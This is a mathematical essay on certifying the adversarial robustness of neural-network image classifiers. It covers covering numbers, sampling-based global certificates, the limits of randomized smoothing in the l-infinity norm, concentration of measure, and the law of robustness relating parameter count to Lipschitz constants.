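By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, the functions on $[0,1]^d$ with values between $-1$ and 1 and Lipschitz constant at most $L$ form a compact family, so a finite list approximates them all to within any given $\varepsilon$. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov worked out in 1959 how long such lists have to be. The smallest possible number $N(\varepsilon)$, called the covering number, satisfies

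$$\log N(\varepsilon) \approx \left(\frac L\varepsilon\right)^d$$

up to factors that depend on $d$. The dimension sits in an exponent that is itself in an exponent.

A construction shows why the list must be so long. Let $L = 1$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Divide the box into $4^d$ cubes of side $1/4$. On each cube, place either a bump or a dent whose size at each point is the distance to the cube's surface, so that it reaches $\pm0.125$ at the centre. Every choice of bumps and dents gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1. Two different choices are 0.25 apart at the centre of some cube, so no single function can be within 0.1 of both. The list therefore needs at least $2^{4^d}$ entries, which is 65,536 for $d = 2$ and about $10^{315{,}653}$ for $d = 10$.

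A family can have a small shared modulus and still be far too large to certify by checking a list of representatives. Networks of one architecture form a much smaller family than all Lipschitz functions, because $p$ bounded parameters determine each member. For these networks, $\log N(\varepsilon)$ grows roughly in proportion to $p$, which is used below in the law of robustness.

### Sampling inputs instead of covering them

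*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee whose sample size does not depend on $d$. It achieves this by covering almost every input that the data distribution produces instead of every input.

Their method needs a procedure, which they call a robustness oracle, that takes an input and returns its robustness, the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. It also uses the classifier's confidence, the softmax probability of the predicted class. Each input then gives a point in the plane whose coordinates are its robustness and confidence. For a radius $\rho$ and a confidence level $\kappa$, the counterexamples are the inputs with robustness below $\rho$ and confidence at least $\kappa$, which lie in a quarter-plane.

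The next step is to draw enough random inputs that, with high probability, every such quarter-plane of probability at least $\varepsilon$ contains at least one of them. (Blohm and colleagues call this sample an $\varepsilon$-net, but unlike the nets above, it is defined by probability rather than distance.) If the sample contains no counterexample for some $\rho$ and $\kappa$, then counterexamples have total probability below $\varepsilon$.

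How many inputs this takes depends on how flexible the quarter-planes are. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points from which the sets in question can pick out every possible subset. For these quarter-planes it is 2. They cannot do it with three points, because a quarter-plane that contains both the most robust point and the least confident one also contains the third. With failure probability $\alpha$, a sufficient sample size is any $s$ with

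$$s \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon\ln 2}\Bigl(\ln\tfrac1\alpha + 2\ln(2s) - \ln\bigl(1 - e^{-s\varepsilon/8}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The formula does not depend on the input dimension because the whole argument is two-dimensional. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, it gives 989,534 inputs, whether they are MNIST digits or large photographs.

Blohm and colleagues used this number in some of their experiments, with another 0.005 of failure probability for estimating how common each confidence level is. The resulting guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, fewer than 1% of the inputs on which the classifier's confidence is at least $\kappa$ have robustness below $\rho$. One sample supports this for all pairs of $\rho$ and $\kappa$ with no counterexamples in it, provided that at least 1% of inputs reach confidence $\kappa$. In 211 of 230 runs on 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the rate of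 violations on separate test images stayed within the guarantee. Runs on the largest network, which had over 9 million parameters, took 39 minutes on average after ordinary training and about five hours after adversarial training.

The guarantee ignores rare inputs, which an attacker can search for. It does not establish anything for certain about any particular input, and it does not cover the highest confidence levels, because too few sampled inputs reach them. The guarantee also depends on the oracle's accuracy. Many of the experiments used the PGD attack as the oracle, which can miss a nearby input with a different class, so those results bound how often PGD succeeds, not how often a successful perturbation exists.

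The sample also has to come from the right distribution. Blohm and colleagues imitated fresh data by adding Gaussian noise to validation images, and they suggest this as one reason for the violations. If the sampling distribution and the true one can differ by $\Lambda$ in the probability they give to any event, the guaranteed rate rises from $\varepsilon/p_{\min}$ to

$$\frac{\varepsilon + \Lambda}{p_{\min} - \Lambda},$$

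where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest share of inputs that must reach the confidence level. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $p_{\min} = 0.01$, a mismatch of only 0.001 raises the rate from 1% to 12%.

For a family of models, the work required by sampling grows differently from the work required by a shared modulus. One can cover 1,000 models at once by dividing the allowed failure probability by 1,000, which raises the sample from 0.99 million to about 1.2 million inputs. But the oracle has to run on every input for every model, which takes about 1.2 billion local checks. One also has to choose the models before sampling starts.

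*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) takes a related approach and estimates the average robustness risk to within $\varepsilon$. On the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean. Estimating a risk between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 samples, again in any dimension. As before, the average risk can be low even when the model is fragile on some inputs.

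### Changing the norm

Converting a certificate to another norm also makes its guarantee depend on $d$. If every coordinate changes by at most $a$, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most $a\sqrt d$, with equality when every coordinate changes by exactly $a$. A common attack benchmark allows each colour value to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

| Input | Coordinates $d$ | Largest $\ell_2$ length of an $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$ radius implied by an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, in steps of 1/255 |
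|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.88 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 1.74 | 4.6 |
| 224 by 224 colour image | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.66 |

The last entry is less than one step. No value in an image stored with 256 levels per colour can change by less than a step, so an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, when converted to an $\ell_\infty$ certificate, covers no altered image. It is still meaningful as an $\ell_2$ certificate, since it covers large changes to a few pixels. The certificate at 36/255 in most CIFAR-10 tables has the same problem, as it guarantees only 0.65 of a step in $\ell_\infty$.

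The conversion is tight for some functions. The function $f(x) = (x_1 + \cdots + x_d)/\sqrt d$ is 1-Lipschitz in $\ell_2$, but raising every coordinate by $a$ raises its output by $a\sqrt d$. To avoid the factor $\sqrt d$, one has to prove a modulus directly in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A modulus without that factor excludes this $f$ and many other functions that add up small contributions from many pixels.

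### Why other noise does not rescue smoothing

Gaussian smoothing gives an $\ell_2$ radius that depends only on $\sigma$ and the class probabilities, so its $\ell_\infty$ radius is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Certifying an $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255 on a 224 by 224 colour image requires an $\ell_2$ radius of 12.2. Even if the base classifier gave the same answer on all of 100,000 noisy copies, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 3.2, while colour values range only from 0 to 1.

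Three papers from 2020 show that noise of other shapes is not much better suited to $\ell_\infty$ than Gaussian noise, even though Gaussian noise treats all directions alike.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider any noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, with a symmetric continuous distribution and variance $\sigma^2$. If the two highest class probabilities are $p_A \ge 1/2$ and $p_B$, the largest $\ell_\infty$ radius that smoothing can certify is at most

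$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. It outputs class $A$ when the sum is below one threshold and class $B$ when the sum is above a higher threshold. The noise in the sum has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt d$, so by Chebyshev's inequality both thresholds lie within a modest multiple of $\sigma\sqrt d$ of the sum at $x$. Raising every coordinate by $a$ raises the sum by $ad$, so an $a$ of order $\sigma/\sqrt d$ is enough to change the smoothed prediction, whatever the shape of the noise.

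With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$, $p_B = 0.1$ and $d = 150{,}528$, the bound is 0.73 of a colour step. Gaussian noise achieves 0.42, so replacing it could improve the radius by a factor of less than 1.75. Some noise distributions do much worse. Kumar and colleagues prove that uniform noise between $-b$ and $b$ in each coordinate gives an $\ell_\infty$ radius below $2b/d$.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They ask how much noise $Z$ is necessary if the smoothed prediction must survive every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $r$, for every base classifier, whenever the top class leads by more than $g$ in probability. Their answer is

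$$\mathbb E\,\|Z\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{r^2d^2}{800}\cdot\frac{1-g}{g^2},$$

so the average variance per coordinate must grow in proportion to $d$. If the guarantee holds for every base classifier, then no classifier can reliably tell the noise from a shifted copy of it. The $\ell_\infty$ ball contains shifts of length about $r\sqrt d$ in at least $d/2$ perpendicular directions, and hiding each one takes noise of comparable size in its direction. Adding up the variances gives a total of order $r^2d^2$.

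The constant 800 makes this lower bound loose. For $r = 8/255$, $g = 0.5$ and a 224 by 224 image, it requires an average standard deviation of at least 0.61 per colour value, while Gaussian smoothing would need about 18. The theorem establishes how the noise must grow with image size, but not how much noise a given size requires.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves the broadest of the three results. Smoothing that uses only the class probabilities under noise cannot achieve nontrivial certified accuracy beyond an $\ell_\infty$ radius of order $1/\sqrt d$, even if the noise distribution varies with the input.

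A method that uses more information than the class probabilities does not meet that condition, so it may avoid the problem. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) suggests double-sampling smoothing, which uses a second noise distribution, as one possible solution. The same review reports an older counterargument that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of four neighbouring pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so an image with four times as many pixels could take twice the $\sigma$, which would exactly cancel the factor $\sqrt d$. But this works only when the extra pixels repeat what their neighbours show, not when they carry the detail that distinguishes the classes.

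The certified $\ell_2$ radius also has a limit. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a theorem by Wu and colleagues that bounds it by $5/\sqrt d$ times a quantile of the noise vector's length. A Gaussian noise vector has length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, so for Gaussian noise the bound is about $5\sigma$ at every $d$, unless practically all noisy copies get the same class. This limit shrinks with $d$ only if one holds the total length of the noise fixed as the image grows.

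### Concentration: when every score is nearly constant

So far the shared modulus itself has been harmless. On some data distributions it also limits the margins. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, call a distribution on $\mathbb R^d$ $c$-isoperimetric if every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies

$$P\bigl(|f(x) - \mathbb E f| \ge t\bigr) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

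for all $t \ge 0$. Gaussian data with variance $1/d$ in every coordinate satisfy this with $c = 1$, and so, with some other constant, do uniform data on the unit sphere. In both cases the inputs have length about 1, and two random inputs are about 1.41 apart.

For $d = 3072$, $L = 1$ and $c = 1$, the probability that $f$ differs from its mean by 0.1 or more is at most $2e^{-15.4}$, about one in 2.3 million. The function is therefore almost constant on nearly all of the data, although a 1-Lipschitz function could in principle differ by 1.41 between two typical inputs. A score that is almost constant cannot give large margins to two classes that are both common.

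The problem affects any classifier that splits the inputs evenly between two classes, not only Lipschitz networks. Let $s(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input of the other class, with a plus sign in the first class and a minus sign in the second. This function is 1-Lipschitz however steep the classifier is, so the inequality applies to it. The mean of $s$ must lie between -0.030 and 0.030, because otherwise the inequality would imply that one class has less than half of the inputs. At least 99% of inputs also have $s$ within 0.059 of its mean. They therefore lie within 0.09 of an input that gets the other class, and no method can certify them beyond that radius.

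These distances are relative to inputs of length 1, and the limit is less severe in pixel units. If each of the 3,072 colour values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, then 0.09 would correspond to an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.2, which is larger than the usual target radii of published CIFAR-10 certificates.

Real images also form clusters rather than being isotropic, and a 1-Lipschitz score can be high on one cluster and low on another. Concentration then helps, because if the score for "cat" has a large mean on the cluster of cats, nearly every cat gets a score close to that mean, so few have small margins.

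Within a cluster, images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke cite effective-dimension estimates of slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. With $d = 40$, the limit rises from 0.09 to 0.78, and with $d = 10$ it exceeds the distance between two typical inputs, so it excludes nothing. Bubeck and Sellke add that it is unclear how accurate such estimates are for this purpose, because data that vary little in size behave as if their dimension were higher.

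A low effective dimension would also make nets smaller if they only had to cover realistic images. At the same five points per direction, 10 dimensions take about 10 million points, but 40 still take about $10^{28}$. A low effective dimension does not improve the conversion between norms, because an attacker can change every pixel and need not produce a realistic image.

### The law of robustness

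Bubeck and Sellke use concentration to prove that a small model cannot both memorise noisy data and have a small Lipschitz constant. Their theorem concerns models with a single numerical output and $n$ independent training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, with $y_i$ between $-1$ and 1. It assumes that

- $p$ parameters of at most polynomial size describe each model, and a small change in the parameters changes the output by a proportionally small amount at every input;
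- the inputs follow a $c$-isoperimetric distribution or a mixture of several;
- the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible prediction from $x$ has an average squared error $v > 0$.

With high probability over the training data, every model in the class whose average squared training error is at most $v - \varepsilon$ then has a Lipschitz constant of at least

$$L \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt v}\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

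where the symbol hides constants and logarithmic factors. For labels of $\pm1$, of which a random 5% have the wrong sign, the noise level is $v = 0.19$. A model with a lower training error has partly memorised which labels are wrong.

The proof first estimates the probability that one fixed function $f$ fits random data. In the simplest case, the labels are random signs and the fit must be exact. The values 1 and $-1$ are 2 apart, so at least one is at distance 1 or more from the mean of $f$. By the concentration inequality, $f$ takes that value at a random input with probability at most $2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}$. About half of the $n$ examples have that label, and they are independent, so the probability that $f$ fits them all is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants.

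Next, consider $N$ functions, all with Lipschitz constant at most $L$. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most $N$ times as large, or

$$\exp\!\left(\log N - \frac{nd}{L^2}\right).$$

This is tiny unless $\log N$ is at least of order $nd/L^2$. A fine grid of parameter settings approximates an infinite model class with $p$ parameters, and the logarithm of the number of grid points is about $p$ times a logarithmic factor. So some model can fit the data only if $p \gtrsim nd/L^2$, or equivalently $L \gtrsim \sqrt{nd/p}$. For inexact fits, the full proof replaces "fits every label" with "correlates with the noise in the labels".

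The theorem covers every member of a family with a shared Lipschitz bound. If that bound is below the threshold, no member can fit the noisy labels with error below the noise level, however long it trains. With the size of CIFAR-10, $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3072$, and a million parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about 12. A family with the bound $L = 2$ would need about 38 million parameters before the theorem allows such a fit. These figures omit the constants, so they only indicate the scale.

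This is not necessarily a disadvantage, because the best possible predictor has a training error of about $v$ and the theorem does not prevent it from being smooth. A small shared bound rules out memorising the noise, which is standard practice in deep learning but not a goal in itself. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level avoids the law's conclusion. Training a large network and then compressing it does not, since the number of remaining parameters determines the threshold up to a logarithmic factor.

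In the other direction, about $nd$ parameters are enough for a smooth fit. In high dimension, random inputs on the unit sphere are at least 1 apart with overwhelming probability. Placing a bump of radius 1 and height $y_i$ at each training input therefore gives a sum that fits every label, with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with $n$ or $d$. Storing the positions and heights takes $n(d+1)$ numbers.

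The law's predictions for real data are only as reliable as the estimate of the data's effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with published experiments on adversarially trained MNIST networks, and call the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts between 1 and 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, they guess an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixels and conclude that robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters. But an effective dimension of 40, an estimate they also cite, would give about 600 million, which is within the range of robust ImageNet networks at the time.

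### Without isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, remove the assumption on the inputs and require only that they lie in a ball of radius 1. Concentration still holds, but without the factor $d$ in the exponent, and the bound weakens to

$$L \;\gtrsim\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac np}.$$

For 50,000 images and a million parameters, $\sqrt{n/p}$ is 0.22 instead of 12, so the lower bound hardly constrains the model. Wu and colleagues infer that a parameter count close to the number of examples may be enough for a smooth fit. Their theorem is consistent with this but does not prove it, because a weaker lower bound does not imply that smoother models exist.

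They also prove a bound that holds for any model class, however many parameters it has:

$$L \;\gtrsim\; \varepsilon\, n^{1/d}.$$

The reason is the covering argument from the start of this section, applied in reverse. A bounded region can hold only so many well-separated inputs. Once $n$ exceeds that number, some inputs lie within about $n^{-1/d}$ of each other, and fitting their conflicting noisy labels requires a steep function. High dimension helps by keeping the inputs apart. With 60,000 examples, $n^{1/d}$ is 3.0 for $d = 10$ and practically 1 for $d = 784$. Wu and colleagues suggest padding the data with extra coordinates to spread the inputs out.

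### The law for classifiers

Both results concern numerical outputs. Rescaling a classifier's scores changes their Lipschitz constant but not its predictions. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses class stability, $S(f)$, which is the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. A high $S(f)$ means that predictions are robust on average, although individual predictions may still be fragile.

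They assume isoperimetric inputs, some mild regularity conditions and a finite set $\mathcal F$ of classifiers with $\log|\mathcal F| \ge n$. This logarithm plays the role of the parameter count $p$. If even the best classifier in $\mathcal F$ makes errors at some positive rate, then with high probability every classifier whose training error is lower than that rate by a fixed amount satisfies

$$S(f) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}.$$

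This bound is the reciprocal of the one in the law of robustness, and it limits a distance instead of a Lipschitz constant. When the number of parameters $p$ is close to $n$, the average distance is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$, and a distance of order 1 requires at least about $nd$ parameters. Because the result doesn't assume continuity, it also covers networks with heavily rounded weights, and von Berg and colleagues consider it well suited to transformers, whose attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant.

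On a single isotropic cluster, however, adding parameters does not make a useful classifier much more stable. The argument with the signed distance $s(x)$ already limits the average distance to order $1/\sqrt d$ for every classifier that assigns a substantial share of the inputs to each class, however many parameters it has. The classifiers that exceed this limit resemble the sum of bumps, predicting one class almost everywhere and the other only in tiny regions around memorised examples. For classifiers useful in practice, the law is informative mainly when the data form several clusters, and von Berg and colleagues say that their framework extends to such mixtures.

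For infinite families of networks with Lipschitz scores, they prove a similar law using a measure based on score margins, called normalized co-stability. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both measures increased with network width and followed the same trend as test accuracy, while traditional measures based on weight norms were largely uninformative. These results fit the theory, but wider networks differ from narrow ones in many ways, so the experiments do not show that the extra parameters are necessary for the extra stability.
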